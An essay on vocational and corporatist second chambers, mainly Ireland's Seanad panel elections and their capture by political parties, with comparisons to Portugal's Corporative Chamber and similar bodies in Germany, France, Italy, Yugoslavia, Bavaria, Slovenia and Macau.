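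Vocationalism had another Irish source. *Seanad 100* (Lynch, 2022), a research note for the Irish parliament, quotes Darrell Figgis, who helped draft the 1922 constitution. Figgis believed that ancient Ireland had governed itself partly through councils of judges, historians and poets. The constitution allowed parliament to create vocational councils, but parliament never did.

Éamon de Valera, the head of government, had more practical concerns. The first Senate, which its founders intended partly to reassure the Protestant minority, could delay bills for nine months, and later for 18 months. It held up several of his measures, and he abolished it in 1936. Lynch argues that de Valera would accept a new Senate only if it improved legislation and had neither the power nor the desire to obstruct the government.

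De Valera appointed a commission to suggest a design. A minority of its members wanted vocational organisations to propose most of the candidates and the Dáil, the lower house, to choose among them. De Valera followed the minority's report more closely than the majority's. O'Donoghue notes that Frank MacDermot and Sir John Keane, who had both supported the minority report, disapproved of giving the vote to the Dáil. Seán MacEntee, a senior figure in de Valera's party, Fianna Fáil, told him that the system's defects were "obvious" and suggested giving a vote to every local politician.

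In the final version, Dáil deputies and seven members of each county or city council elected 43 senators from the five panels. University graduates elected six more, and the prime minister appointed the other 11. These appointments nearly always give the government a majority.

The politicians' vote was probably meant to be temporary. Article 19 of the constitution allows parliament to let vocational bodies elect some senators directly, once Ireland has suitable ones. In 1939 the government asked a commission led by a Catholic bishop, Michael Browne, to plan for a more vocational society. The commission paid little attention to Article 19 in its report and proposed more radical changes, which the government ignored. No government has used the article.

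The panels didn't fit the Catholic doctrine very well either. The political scientist Basil Chubb pointed out that they put "Labour" and "Industry and Commerce" on separate lists, which divides people by class, something Pius XI had hoped to avoid.

### Bogus bodies and bought votes

According to an essay on the website History Hub, the electorate in the early elections was 138 deputies and 217 councillors, and a single ballot paper covered all 43 panel seats. In the first election, in the spring of 1938, 330 people voted, so eight votes were enough to win a seat (330 divided by 44, one more than the number of seats, is 7.5). An official warned that an unscrupulous candidate needed to buy only eight or nine votes.

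Some people found it easier to get nominated by setting up or using an obscure organisation. The Ballingarry Cottage Tenants and Rural Workers Association came from a Limerick village of fewer than 500 people, but it had the same nominating power as the whole trade union movement. Two of its nominees, both from Fianna Fáil, won seats in 1938. A deputy called the association bogus and said it had no books, treasurer or secretary. The Labour Party boycotted the election in protest. The Royal Irish Academy, the College of Surgeons and the teachers' associations got no one elected.

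A second election followed that August. Some candidates who had received few or no votes in March now topped the poll, and rumours of bribery spread. The police found no one willing to repeat an allegation on the record, and de Valera complained that there was no way to punish people who made such claims but would not stand by them.

In 1944 James Derwin, a civil servant, paid a councillor £65 and shortly afterwards paid £50 for the vote of a detective posing as an elector. Electors kept their ballot papers for two weeks, so a buyer could watch them vote. They could also sell a first preference, change the "1" to a "10" and sell the first preference again. Derwin pleaded guilty to bribery, and a court sentenced his stepbrother John Corr, a former chairman of Dublin County Council, to three months in prison. The £115 Derwin had paid was more than a quarter of his annual salary. The prosecution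 called him a pawn of others, but the state prosecuted no one behind him except Corr.

The Seanad Electoral (Panel Members) Act 1947 responded to these abuses by giving each panel its own ballot paper, defining what counted as a nominating body, and requiring electors to mark their papers in front of an official. It also gave a vote to every county and city councillor and to outgoing senators, which raised the electorate to about 900. At the 2025 election a seat on the Agricultural Panel took about 96 votes, 12 times as many as in 1938. History Hub found no evidence of bribery after the Act. But the Act also created a large electorate of party members whose votes the parties could predict.

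### How a panel election works

The Act still governs panel elections. The official handbook from the Houses of the Oireachtas, *Seanad General Election, January 2025 and Bye-Elections to 2020-2025 Seanad* (2026), describes each stage of the most recent one.

The clerk of the Senate keeps a register of nominating bodies and revises it every year between January and March. To register, a body must be non-profit and have work or members connected with the panel's field, and it can register for only one panel. The register for the 2025 election listed 120 bodies, including the Irish Congress of Trade Unions and the Native Irish Honey Bee Society.

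Each panel has two lists of candidates. The registered bodies nominate people to the first, which politicians call the outside list. Any four members of parliament can nominate someone to the second, the inside list. The law guarantees each list a minimum number of seats, such as four of the 11 on the Agricultural Panel.

The number of candidates a body can propose depends on how many other bodies share its panel. The clerk doubles the largest number of seats the outside list could win, divides by the number of bodies and rounds up. For the Agricultural Panel, that is 14 divided by 12, which rounds up to two candidates each. The Labour Panel has only two bodies, so each may propose seven.

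| Panel | Seats | Nominating bodies | Candidates each may propose | Candidates they proposed in 2025 | Seats these candidates won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and Educational | 5 | 35 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Agricultural | 11 | 12 | 2 | 19 | 6 |
| Labour | 11 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Industrial and Commercial | 9 | 48 | 1 | 18 | 5 |
| Administrative | 7 | 23 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 120 | | 71 | 22 |

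After nominations close, the clerk and a High Court judge check that every candidate has "knowledge and practical experience" of the panel's field. No law defines the phrase. In 1969 two members of a teachers' union wanted to stand on the Labour Panel, but the clerk thought teachers belonged on the Cultural and Educational one. A judge ruled that they qualified for Labour, and that candidates needed more than union membership but did not need specialised knowledge. In 2020 the test excluded Paul Hayes, who knew about fishing but could not show practical experience of it.

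Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the test is. The 2025 handbook uses identical words to credit all 28 agricultural candidates with knowledge and practical experience of "agriculture and allied interests". Many were farmers, but several gave no occupation except politics.

The voters are the members of the newly elected Dáil, the outgoing Senate and all county and city councils. There can be as many as 1,183 of them, including 949 councillors, but vacant seats reduced the electorate to 1,171 in 2025. Each voter receives five ballot papers, one for each panel, so the same politicians choose the senators for farming, labour and culture. Almost all of them vote, with 1,164 returning their papers in 2025.

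Rural areas used to have far more than their share of these voters. Kavanagh (2011), in *Seanad Elections*, calculated that Leitrim, the least populated county, had one councillor for every 1,316 people, while Fingal, in the Dublin suburbs, had one for every 10,000. A 2014 law made the number of councillors somewhat more proportional to population.

Voters rank the candidates. The clerk treats each ballot as 1,000 votes so that, when a candidate has more votes than needed, fractions of a ballot can pass to the voters' next choices. On the Agricultural Panel in 2025, 1,148 valid ballots counted as 1,148,000 votes, and a candidate needed just over a twelfth of them, or 95,667, to be sure of one of the 11 seats. Near the end of the count, Maria Byrne of Fine Gael was ahead of Labour's Angela Feeney by 116 votes, about a ninth of one ballot. Feeney was eliminated and Byrne took a seat.

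### How the parties took over the nominations

Until the 1980s, candidates from the outside list usually won only the minimum of 16 seats across the five panels. The politicians who voted preferred the party candidates on the inside list, and without the minimum they would probably have elected even fewer specialists. Then organisations that had been nominating specialists began nominating party politicians instead. According to the handbook, the outside list won between 19 and 24 seats at each of the nine elections from 1989 to 2025.

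The vocational bodies' candidates had changed, so this may be less of a gain for the bodies than it looks on paper. In 2025 the outside list won 14 seats on the Cultural and Educational, Agricultural and Labour panels. According to their own descriptions in the handbook, all 14 winners held or had held elected office. Eleven belonged to Fianna Fáil or Fine Gael, the two largest parties in the government. One belonged to Labour and two were independents.

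The organisations had a reason to switch, since specialists without party support do badly. In 2025, Angela Flynn, a lecturer nominated by the Irish Federation of University Teachers, received no first-preference votes. Adrian Cummins, the chief executive of the Restaurants Association of Ireland, had nominations from eight trade bodies and received eight first preferences. Matt Dempsey, a farmer and agricultural journalist nominated by the Royal Dublin Society, received nine. Lynch explains that the bodies have an incentive to nominate party people because parties control the electorate.

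Some organisations used to nominate people who had no chance of being elected. In 1980 the statistician Roy Geary called it "ludicrous" that the Royal Irish Academy routinely put forward its president, who could expect few votes and sometimes got none.

The order of nominations also helps the parties. In December 2024 the outside list closed on the 18th and the inside list on the 31st. Party leaders could therefore see which of their people already had an organisation's nomination before choosing their own nominees.

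Parties also have to spread their strong candidates over both lists because each list must fill a minimum number of seats. In 2007, Fine Gael's Terence Slowey had more votes than Fianna Fáil's Ann Ormonde on the Cultural and Educational Panel, but he lost to her because the count had to fill one list's minimum and he was on the other list. A newspaper blamed Fine Gael's "poor planning".

The ballot is secret, but vote transfers show how loyal voters are to their parties. When Sharon Tolan of Fine Gael was eliminated on the Cultural and Educational Panel in 2025, 30 of her 33 ballots went to other Fine Gael candidates. When Mikey Sheehy of Fianna Fáil was eliminated, 51 of his 62 stayed with his party. Parties can estimate fairly well how many seats they will win, and they avoid running many more candidates than that.

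### Disputes over the right to nominate

Since Ballingarry, other organisations have been accused of existing only to make nominations. Some nominating bodies are very small, and the legal minimum annual subscription is still the £250 set in 1947 (now €317.43). Nobody has shown how many of today's bodies would disappear if they lost the right to nominate, and most registered bodies are plainly real organisations.

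The most serious dispute was over the Labour Panel. In 1987 the Irish Congress of Trade Unions tried to remove the panel's only other nominating body, the Irish Conference of Professional and Service Associations, from the register. Congress argued that the Conference had no independent existence and that its members were professional associations, not trade unions. The appeal board rejected the complaint without deciding whether these claims were true, because it held that one registered body could not object to another's registration.

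At the time, the journalist Patrick Nolan observed that the Conference's nominees, who came from Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, had been more successful than Congress's Labour Party nominees. The Conference's nominees also did better in 2025, when four of its five candidates won seats, including the estate agent Robbie Gallagher, who topped the poll. Two of Congress's six candidates won, and one of them, Joe O'Reilly of Fine Gael, also had the Conference's nomination. The Conference seems to be useful to the two big parties mainly because it gives them a route onto the outside list that does not depend on the unions. That does not prove the 1987 complaint, since a genuine association could also choose to nominate politicians.

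In 2014 Fine Gael ran John McNulty in a by-election on the Cultural and Educational Panel. Shortly before, Heather Humphreys, a Fine Gael minister, had appointed him to the board of the Irish Museum of Modern Art. Many people thought the appointment was meant to give him the cultural experience he lacked. After an outcry he gave up his campaign and asked people not to vote for him, though his name was still on the ballot paper. In this kind of gaming, a party adds to a candidate's record without changing the register.

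The right to nominate candidates can also give people a reason to fight for control of a nominating body, though other motives may be stronger. In 2018 two separate meetings of the Irish Greyhound Owners and Breeders Federation elected rival committees. The clerk accepted the newer committee, but an appeal board later decided that he should have kept the old one on the register while the matter was in doubt. The federation still had its two nominations in 2025 and used one for Eileen Lynch, a solicitor and Fine Gael councillor, who won a seat.

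### The 2025 results by party

The handbook lists the winners without their parties. Adding each senator's affiliation gives the following result.

| Panel | Fianna Fáil | Fine Gael | Sinn Féin | Smaller parties | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and Educational | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agricultural | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Labour | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Industrial and Commercial | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
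| Administrative | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Parties won 37 of the 43 seats. Smaller parties won five, with two going to Labour and one each to the Greens, Aontú and the Social Democrats. The parties' shares were similar on every panel, as one would expect when the same people vote on all five. The Labour Party won one of the 11 seats on the Labour Panel, while Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael won six between them.

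The prime minister's 11 appointments all went to the same two parties, giving them 37 of the Senate's 60 seats. It was the first time since 1989 that no independent was among the appointees.

People also move easily between the two houses. Eleven outgoing senators had just won seats in the Dáil, and three members of the outgoing Dáil won seats in the Senate. Senators can change panels as well, and Joe O'Reilly has represented three. In 1942 Senator John Counihan tried and failed to organise a meeting of everyone elected from the Agricultural Panel, and Chubb thought nobody else had ever tried.

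### How the Senate still differs from the Dáil

Lynch and Groves (2022) give the fullest defence of the Senate in *Seanad Éireann*. Both work for the Irish parliament, so they know the chamber well but are hardly neutral about it. Groves, as clerk of the Senate, runs the elections described above.

Lynch and Groves accept that the Senate is not a truly vocational chamber, but deny that it copies the Dáil. Most of its electors are councillors, who win their seats at a different time from deputies, so the parties' strengths can differ between the two houses. This mattered little in 2025, since the local and general elections both took place in 2024. Lynch and Groves also find that debate in the Senate is less partisan, partly because a government doesn't need the Senate's confidence to stay in office.

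The Senate has defeated only two government bills since 1937 and can delay a bill for only 90 days, but it does change legislation. Ministers often accept a senator's argument and return with their own amendment. In 2000 senators found a loophole in a proposed ban on opinion polls before elections, and the government withdrew the ban. Two later bills, on wildlife and on the appointment of judges, lapsed after long debates in the Senate.

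The university senators account for much of the difference. Nine of the 13 senators who sponsored the most bills of their own between 1922 and early 2021 sat for the universities. All six university winners in 2025 were independents. Several prime ministers have used their appointments to bring in people from outside party politics, including peace campaigners from Northern Ireland. But neither group comes from the vocational panels, so this evidence is a stronger case for having some senators whom politicians do not elect than for the panels.

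The panels have become a little more open. In 2011, according to Kavanagh, three parties won all seven seats on the Administrative Panel. Since 2014 a few independents have won panel seats, mainly because voters have elected more independent councillors. Eileen Flynn, the first senator from the Irish Traveller community, entered the Senate as an appointee in 2020. In 2025 she won an Administrative Panel seat with 115 first preferences, which shows that politicians will sometimes elect an outsider they already know.

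In 2021 the Senate began holding vocational debates, in which a senator can propose a motion related to his or her panel and colleagues from the same panel speak first. The first two debates covered sexual harassment and bullying in colleges, and maternity and paternity leave for county and city councillors, who cast most of the votes in panel elections.

O'Donoghue points out that vocational behaviour is hard to measure. If a trade unionist in the Labour Party sits for the Labour Panel and speaks mostly about labour, nobody can tell whether the senator is acting for the occupation or the party. The best evidence would come from votes in which the occupation and the party disagreed, but nobody seems to have collected them.

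### The 2013 referendum and reform since

In October 2013 the government asked voters to abolish the Senate. Posters for abolition promised to save €20 million and have fewer politicians. In her radio column *It's Crude And It's Wrong*, the journalist O'Leary (2013) replied that the saving was imaginary, partly because the state would have to pay the senators' pensions. She agreed that the Senate badly needed reform, but thought abolishing it would silence people whom governments would prefer not to hear. The government also complained that the Senate had been a poor watchdog during Ireland's boom and bust. O'Leary answered that the financial regulator had been no better, and the government had reformed the regulator instead of closing it.

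Voters kept the Senate on a low turnout. Many opponents of abolition had campaigned for a different Senate, so the result was not an endorsement of the vocational panels.

Two years later a working group under the former senator Maurice Manning proposed one. According to the political website Slugger O'Toole (2015), the public would directly elect 36 senators, 30 from the panels and six from the universities. Politicians would elect only 13. The group wanted to keep vocational representation in a "modernised" form. Every adult citizen could register for one panel of their choice or, if a graduate, for the university seats instead. An official group revised the numbers in 2018, but no government has changed the panels.

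This proposal would have let people choose their own constituency, which would have avoided most arguments about who belongs to an occupation. But a party could have asked its supporters to register wherever they were most useful, so the proposal might have given the parties a new way to win the same seats.

The university seats were the only part of the system that changed. Voters had approved a wider graduate franchise in 1979, but parliament did not act until a Supreme Court judgment forced it to. The Irish Times' *Private college graduates to be excluded from extension of Seanad election* (2024) reported that the new law still left out graduates of private colleges. An Irish Times editorial (2024) called the reform "too little, too late".

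The new six-seat Higher Education constituency had only 71,850 registered voters in September 2026, out of an estimated 800,000 to one million graduates who qualify, according to the Electoral Commission notice *Just 72,000 Registered to Vote in New Seanad Constituency* (Lowney, 2026). The two constituencies it replaced had 188,851 voters between them in 2025, so a law meant to widen the franchise has so far produced a register less than half the size of the old ones combined.

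A by-election in November 2026 showed how little the panels had changed. It filled the Cultural and Educational seat of Seán Kyne of Fine Gael, whom Gael Linn, an Irish-language organisation, had nominated. Only deputies and senators vote in by-elections. Maeve O'Rourke, an academic and lawyer, ran as an independent with the support of Labour and the Social Democrats, but would probably need votes from the government parties, according to *Academic and lawyer Maeve O'Rourke to run for Seanad* (The Irish Times, 2026). Fianna Fáil did not run a candidate, and Burne expected it to support Fine Gael's (*Four candidates vying for seat in Seanad by-election*, 2026). Ray McAdam of Fine Gael, a former lord mayor of Dublin, won the seat (*Fine Gael's Ray McAdam elected to the Seanad*, The Irish Times, 2026).

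### Why the captors were parties

Parties have controlled the Senate since 1938, when its members split on party lines over the choice of a deputy chair. Whether this is capture depends on the Senate's intended purpose. Lynch argues that the constitution and later laws were written to keep it from becoming a vocational chamber. If so, party control is what de Valera intended. The outside list is a better example of capture, because the law reserves it for organisations that represent particular fields. Parties gradually filled it with their own members and have held most of its seats for decades.

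The electoral rules explain most of this. Farmers' organisations can nominate candidates for the Agricultural Panel, but they cannot vote for them or remove a senator who ignores them. A senator who wants to be re-elected has to please councillors. The Irish system gives an organised occupation no way to keep the close watch on its representative that G. D. H. Cole expected.

The Senate's lack of power also makes its seats less useful to trades than to parties. A trade that wants a subsidy or a change in a regulation gains little from a chamber that can only delay bills for 90 days, and would do better to lobby a minister. A party still values a seat because it provides a salary and publicity for someone who has lost a Dáil seat or hopes to win one. Hans Kelsen had predicted that a vocational chamber would either have little power or depend on some outside authority, and both are true of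 the Irish Senate.

In 1959 an official commission proposed that the nominating bodies, rather than politicians, elect the senators on the outside list. Opponents replied that this would bring party politics into those bodies.

Seven of the 48 bodies now registered on the Industrial and Commercial Panel represent hotels, restaurants, pubs or off-licences. If each body had one vote and the outside list filled six seats by the present method of counting, seven votes would be enough to win a seat. The hospitality and drink trades could then elect a senator on their own, and any trade with fewer associations would have a reason to start more.

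## Corporatist chambers in Portugal and elsewhere

The Portuguese government licensed every association and decided which of them would send members to the Corporative Chamber, so nobody could gain seats by starting more associations. Salazar's constitution of 1933 described the country as a "unitary and corporatist" republic. Employers belonged to guilds and employees to national unions, while farm workers and fishermen had local bodies called people's houses and fishermen's houses. Above them, a corporation for each branch of the economy was supposed to bring employers and employees together. Officials approved the statutes of these bodies, confirmed or appointed their leaders, and could suspend or dissolve them.

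The Corporative Chamber (1935–1974) was the only organ of national government in which these bodies had seats. It opened more than 20 years before the first corporations existed.

### How the Chamber lost its power before it opened

Salazar had considered giving corporatist bodies much more power than they received. Ferreira (2008), in *O corporativismo e as instituições do salazarismo*, follows the drafts of the constitution through the first half of 1932. An early version had two houses of parliament, both elected by corporations and provincial councils. Direct voting by individuals then replaced voting by organisations, first for half the deputies and finally for the whole National Assembly and the president. This left the corporatist bodies with an advisory chamber that would do the work of parliamentary committees. Ferreira concludes that corporatism attracted Salazar mostly as an alternative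 to liberal parliaments, and that he had no consistent programme for it.

When the Chamber first met, in January 1935, its members still disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted a place where the leaders of unions and guilds could deal with each other and with the government. Others wanted small, separate groups that would give technical advice when asked. Salazar shared the second view, and it prevailed. Its main advocate, the law professor Domingos Fezas Vital, later became the Chamber's president.

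### Who chose the members

A Corporatist Council, made up of Salazar and a few ministers, controlled 60 of the 88 places planned for 1935. It appointed 44 people directly and chose the organisations that would fill the other 16. The law assigned another 16 places to particular institutions. Organisations were to fill the remaining 12 by agreement among themselves. These went to groups outside the corporatist system, such as universities, charities, sports federations and the Catholic Church. By 1942 the Council controlled 88 of 104 places.

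The Council could also decide that an industry had no organisation fit to represent it and appoint an individual instead. It did not have to give reasons or set a date for handing the place over to an organisation. Between 1935 and 1938 it replaced only four such appointees with the head of an organisation, and all four places were for employers.

In 1935, employers had 37 places in the economic sections and workers had 15. By 1942 the figures were 42 and 16. Even these figures overstate workers' representation. The members for farm labour were the presidents of the general assemblies of the people's houses, and these presidents were landowners. When fishing workers first received a place, in 1938, the Council gave it to Henrique Tenreiro, a naval officer who was also the government's delegate to the guild of cod-fishing shipowners.

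The government's control over appointments weakened after 1958, as the new corporations took over the choice of most members, according to Ferreira's doctoral thesis, *A Câmara Corporativa no Estado Novo* (2009). In *A posição da Câmara Corporativa do salazarismo na organização e na intermediação*, Ferreira calculates that leaders of corporatist bodies held 62 per cent of the places in the Chamber's sections over its whole existence, and individual appointees held 23 per cent.

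Of the 2,426 corporatist bodies that Ferreira identified, just 317 (13 per cent) ever had a leader in the Chamber. Only 39 of the 1,161 people's houses did. This is partly because federations spoke for the smaller bodies beneath them, and 30 of the 32 union federations had a seat at some point. Turnover was also low, with organisations staying for about 12 years on average.

### From a bill to an opinion

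The Chamber had to give an opinion on every bill before the National Assembly could begin to debate it. The government could also ask for the Chamber's views on decrees, which did not go through the Assembly. Neither the Assembly nor the government had to follow the Chamber's advice.

The Chamber's members elected its president, but in practice the president also needed Salazar's confidence. When a bill arrived, the president picked the sections and individuals to examine it. This committee met in private, discussed the bill and chose a rapporteur to write the opinion. It then voted on the draft, first as a whole and then in detail. A simple majority was enough, and the rapporteur had the casting vote. Members who disagreed could attach a statement. The full Chamber normally met only once a year, so a member whom the president did not call had almost nothing to do.

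The Chamber's powers grew slightly over time. From 1935 deputies could adopt the Chamber's replacement text for a bill. From 1951 the Assembly gave preference to the Chamber's wording when it voted on details, and the Chamber could send suggestions to the government, which it did only five times. In 1959 its members joined the body that elected the president of the republic, because Salazar had ended direct presidential elections after the opposition candidate Humberto Delgado caused a political crisis in 1958.

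### Who did the work

Cardoso and Ferreira, in *The Corporatist Chamber of the 'New State' in Portugal*, counted 1,047 members over the chamber's 39 years, of whom only 183 ever wrote an opinion. Only a quarter of these 183 came from the sections for organised interests, which had the most members. About a third were university teachers, 22 per cent had doctorates, and 7 per cent had no degree. Company directors made up 27 per cent, and 21 per cent had held government office.

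Workers had little part in writing the Chamber's opinions. Ferreira found that between 1935 and 1945 members on the employers' side wrote just over 20 of the 180 opinions, and members on the workers' side wrote two. The head of the engineers' professional body wrote one of these, and the president of a people's house assembly wrote the other.

In 1950 Marcello Caetano, a law professor who was then the Chamber's president and would succeed Salazar in 1968, admitted that Portugal was a corporatist state "in name, but not in fact". The version in Cardoso and Ferreira's *A Câmara Corporativa e o Estado Novo em Portugal (1935-1974)* is a little kinder to the regime, with Caetano calling the state corporatist "em intenção" (in intention), which suggests that it might still become so.

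The corporations began to appear in 1957, and their leaders gained many more places in the Chamber. But Ferreira found that leaders of corporatist bodies still signed and wrote few of the opinions. The president continued to call on mainly academics and senior officials, whom the government had appointed as individuals. The unfinished system could explain why the organisations were left out of the early Chamber, but not why they had such a small role in the 1960s.

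### What the opinions changed

The Chamber produced 533 opinions, 51 of them supplementary. Just over half (281) were about the economy and public finance, and another 111 dealt with the political system, including defence and justice. Only 30 were about corporatism itself, a category that includes labour relations. Cardoso and Ferreira suggest this is because the government settled many labour questions by decree, without going through the Assembly.

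Most of the Chamber's opinions proposed changes, and some questioned the substance of a bill. The Chamber was harshest on deputies' bills and sometimes recommended rejecting them entirely. It recommended rejecting only two government proposals in 39 years, and the government dropped both. These two cases are the clearest evidence of the Chamber's influence.

Cardoso and Ferreira also point out that none of the 29 proposals on which the Chamber gave no opinion became law. This shows that the regime followed the formal procedure, but not that the Chamber could block a bill by withholding its opinion, because the committee may have stopped work on bills that their sponsors had already abandoned.

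The Chamber's opinions on economic policy ranged from support to cautious criticism. The opinion on the 1935 law for rebuilding the economy backed the government's investment plan but criticised its lack of clear priorities. In 1945 the engineer Ezequiel de Campos supported a law to create new industries but objected to its neglect of agriculture. Cardoso and Ferreira think such opinions helped give policy its technical basis, but they do not think the Chamber offered a real alternative to that policy. Some opinions also had unintended uses. In 1971 reform-minded deputies arguing for a return to direct presidential elections quoted an opinion written by Caetano, who was by then prime minister.

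### State control and capture by members

As in Hong Kong, a chamber controlled by the state can produce the same record as one captured by its members. Cases where the government and an industry disagree help to tell the two apart, as does knowing who can replace the members and who sets their agenda.

In the Portuguese Chamber, the government or someone it trusted nearly always chose the members and decided what they worked on. Organised interests held most of the seats but did little of the work, which is the opposite of what we would expect if members had captured the Chamber. Disagreements between the Chamber and the government are harder to use as evidence, because the government had chosen most of the people who disagreed with it.

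Industry may still have captured policy by another route. From 1931, a system called industrial conditioning required firms in many industries to get official permission to open or expand a factory. Cardoso and Ferreira think that officials often used it to protect established firms, including some that were not viable. At its height, it covered roughly half of industrial employment. The Directorate-General of Industries made these decisions and the Chamber only commented on the law, so firms that could approach officials directly had little need for a seat in the Chamber. In 1937 the Chamber's rapporteur, Ruy Ulrich, defended the system while asking for corrections. About 14 years later another rapporteur, Pedro Teotónio Pereira, recommended more freedom for some industries.

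Some rapporteurs were company directors. If they regularly wrote opinions on their own industries, business may have had more influence through the Chamber than the small share of work done by guild leaders suggests. Comparing their directorships with the bills they handled, and then with the final laws, would help show whether it did.

### Weimar Germany and France

In 1923 Herman Finer studied Germany's provisional economic council, which a decree of May 1920 had created to review major economic and social bills before they went to parliament. The constitution promised a permanent council to replace it. Economic organisations named most of its 326 members. Employers and employees had equal numbers within each economic group, so that each industry's representatives would take a common position.

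This did not work. According to the German archive portal Archivportal-D, conflict between employers and employees led the council to replace its ten groups with three divisions, one for employers, one for employees and one for everybody else. Workers evidently had more in common with workers in other industries than with their own employers. The full council was also too large and stopped meeting in 1923, leaving its work to eleven standing committees.

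In April 1931 The New Republic, an American magazine, reported that the government had not adopted the council's policies, although its studies had clarified the facts on matters such as rents, cartels and reparations. Parliament was then considering a bill to cut the council to 151 members. Germany never set up the permanent council, and the provisional one closed in March 1934, a year after the Nazis took power.

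The same article was more enthusiastic about France's National Economic Council, which had 47 members and advised the prime minister from 1925. The labour minister chose the organisations, but they picked their own delegates, and the council settled disputes about which organisations should be included. Labour officially had 30 places, against eight for capital and nine for consumers, but 11 of labour's places were for managers. The article argued for a similar council in the United States, so its praise should be treated with some caution.

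### Fascist Italy

In 1939 Mussolini replaced Italy's elected Chamber of Deputies with a Chamber of Fasces and Corporations, which had more than 600 unelected members. They sat in it because they held office in the Fascist Party or in the council of the country's 22 corporations, and they lost the seat when they lost the office. Mussolini had to confirm each member by decree.

On paper, Italy's Chamber of Fasces and Corporations was much stronger than the Portuguese Chamber, because it helped pass laws rather than only commenting on them. In practice, it could discuss only what Mussolini allowed, and small committees approved most bills. Its members were largely party and corporation officials who owed their careers to the regime. The government that replaced Mussolini abolished the chamber in August 1943.

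### Yugoslavia

Communist Yugoslavia came closest to what the guild socialists had wanted. From 1950 elected workers' councils formally ran its factories, and in 1953 the federal parliament gained a Council of Producers. Sectors received seats in the new council according to their output, which gave industrial workers far more weight than peasants, although most Yugoslavs still lived from farming. Finer had warned that measuring occupations by their output would favour the rich ones.

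Yugoslavia's 1963 constitution went further, creating separate federal chambers for the economy, for education and culture, for health and welfare, and for public administration, each with 120 members who worked in that field. A law on schools, for example, needed the agreement of both the education chamber and a general chamber representing citizens. This resembles Cole's plan for a separate body for each function, although Cole wanted people to elect these bodies freely. In Yugoslavia, municipal assemblies made the final choice, and a mass organisation led by the Communist Party managed the nominations. Most members of the federal chambers were managers, officials or professionals, and few were manual workers.

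The chambers could still obstruct the government. In December 1966 the government of Slovenia, one of the six Yugoslav republics, resigned after the health and welfare chamber of the republic's assembly rejected its bill on health insurance contributions. It withdrew the resignation after a compromise. Health and welfare workers had used their votes to resist a change in their own sector's funding, and a communist government had to bargain with them. This is much better evidence that members held power than anything in the Portuguese record. Whether it was capture depends on whether the bill would have harmed patients or only the people who treated them.

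Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution replaced the specialist federal chambers with a system of delegates. Workplaces elected delegations, which sent delegates to a Chamber of Associated Labour in every municipality and republic. Most republics held their first multi-party elections in 1990, and the federation broke up the following year.

### Bavaria

The German state of Bavaria had a Senate of 60 members from 1947 to 1999. Farming and the trade unions had 11 seats each, and the rest went to industry, crafts, the professions, co-operatives, churches, charities, universities and local government. Organisations in each sector chose their own senators, while voters chose the main parliament in competitive elections. The Senate could propose bills, give opinions and object to laws, but parliament could override an objection by an ordinary majority.

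The senators were mostly senior figures in their associations. Their advice could improve the details of a bill, but the associations' lobbyists could do that too, and few members of the public had a reason to notice the Senate. In the 1990s a small environmental party, the ÖDP, collected enough signatures for a referendum on abolishing the Senate. In February 1998 about 69 per cent of voters chose abolition, on a turnout of around 40 per cent. Only about a quarter chose the reformed Senate that parliament had offered as an alternative.

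The campaign was mainly about saving money on an institution that seemed unnecessary, much like the Irish campaign of 2013, so the result does not suggest that Bavarians thought any interest had captured the Senate.

### Slovenia

eolas' *The future of the Seanad*, an Irish magazine article, names Ireland's Senate and Slovenia's National Council as the only second chambers intended to represent vocational interests. (Morocco's upper house also has seats for professional chambers, employers and employees.) Slovenia set up its council after leaving Yugoslavia, and elections to it first took place in 1992. It has 40 members, who serve for five years. Employers, employees, and a group made up of farmers, craftspeople and independent professionals have four seats each. Fields such as education, health and culture share six, and local areas have the other 22.

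The 22 members who represent local interests outnumber all the occupational members together, and many members are mayors. Organisations such as unions and chambers of commerce choose the electors who vote for the occupational members, and local councils choose those who vote for the local members.

The council can propose laws, give opinions and send a law back for a second vote. The law then needs the support of 46 of the main parliament's 90 members, instead of the usual majority of those voting. This can defeat a law if the government has a thin majority or some of its members are absent, but a government that can gather its supporters will win. The council has lasted for more than three decades with this modest power.

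### Macau

Macau, like Hong Kong, is a Chinese territory where some legislators represent sectors, but its legislature has never had a large opposition. *Parliamentary Representation in the Macau Special Administrative Region* (Jang, 2018) covers the Legislative Assembly that sat from 2013 to 2017. Residents elected 14 of its 33 members directly, five sector-based colleges elected 12, and the chief executive appointed seven. Every college had put forward a single list at each election up to 2013, so none of the 12 had faced a contest. The first contest came in 2017, when a rival list won one of the three seats for the professions.

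Jang recorded how members voted on 82 bills and motions, of which the Assembly passed 67. Members were unanimous on 46 and divided on 36. Jang analysed the 36 divided votes with optimal classification, the method that Smyth and colleagues used for Hong Kong, and similar techniques. Members' positions on a single scale from government to opposition explained nearly all of these votes. Most sector members and appointees were at the government end, and most directly elected members were at the opposition end. The main exception among the sector members was Lei Cheng I, from the labour college, who voted more like the directly elected members.

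Jang argues that the divisions show the Assembly was more than a rubber stamp. They show that members disagreed, but sector members and appointees together held 19 of the 33 seats, so the directly elected members could not win without some of their votes. The estimated positions are also imprecise because they are based on only 36 votes.

Casinos, the city's main industry, did not depend on the sector seats for representation. Jang lists six members with notable casino ties, three of whom had won direct elections. These ties made no statistically significant difference to where members stood between government and opposition, but this measure would not reveal special treatment on casino bills.

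### What dictatorship hides

| Chamber | Members | Who chose them | Powers | Who ended up inside | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1935–1974 | 88 places planned in 1935, up to 300 by 1974 | Mostly the government, then mostly the corporations after 1958 | Compulsory but non-binding opinions on bills | Guild and union leaders, with academics and officials doing most of the work | Ended with the dictatorship |
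| Germany, 1920–1934 | 326 | Mostly economic organisations | Opinions on bills | Equal numbers of employers and employees, plus consumers and experts | Full meetings stopped in 1923, closed under the Nazis |
| Italy, 1939–1943 | More than 600 | Party and corporation office, confirmed by Mussolini | Passed laws, on subjects Mussolini allowed | Fascist officials | Abolished after Mussolini fell |
| Yugoslavia, under the 1963 constitution | 120 in each of four chambers | Municipal assemblies, from party-managed nominations | Shared lawmaking in their own fields | Mainly managers, officials and professionals | Replaced by a delegate system in 1974 |
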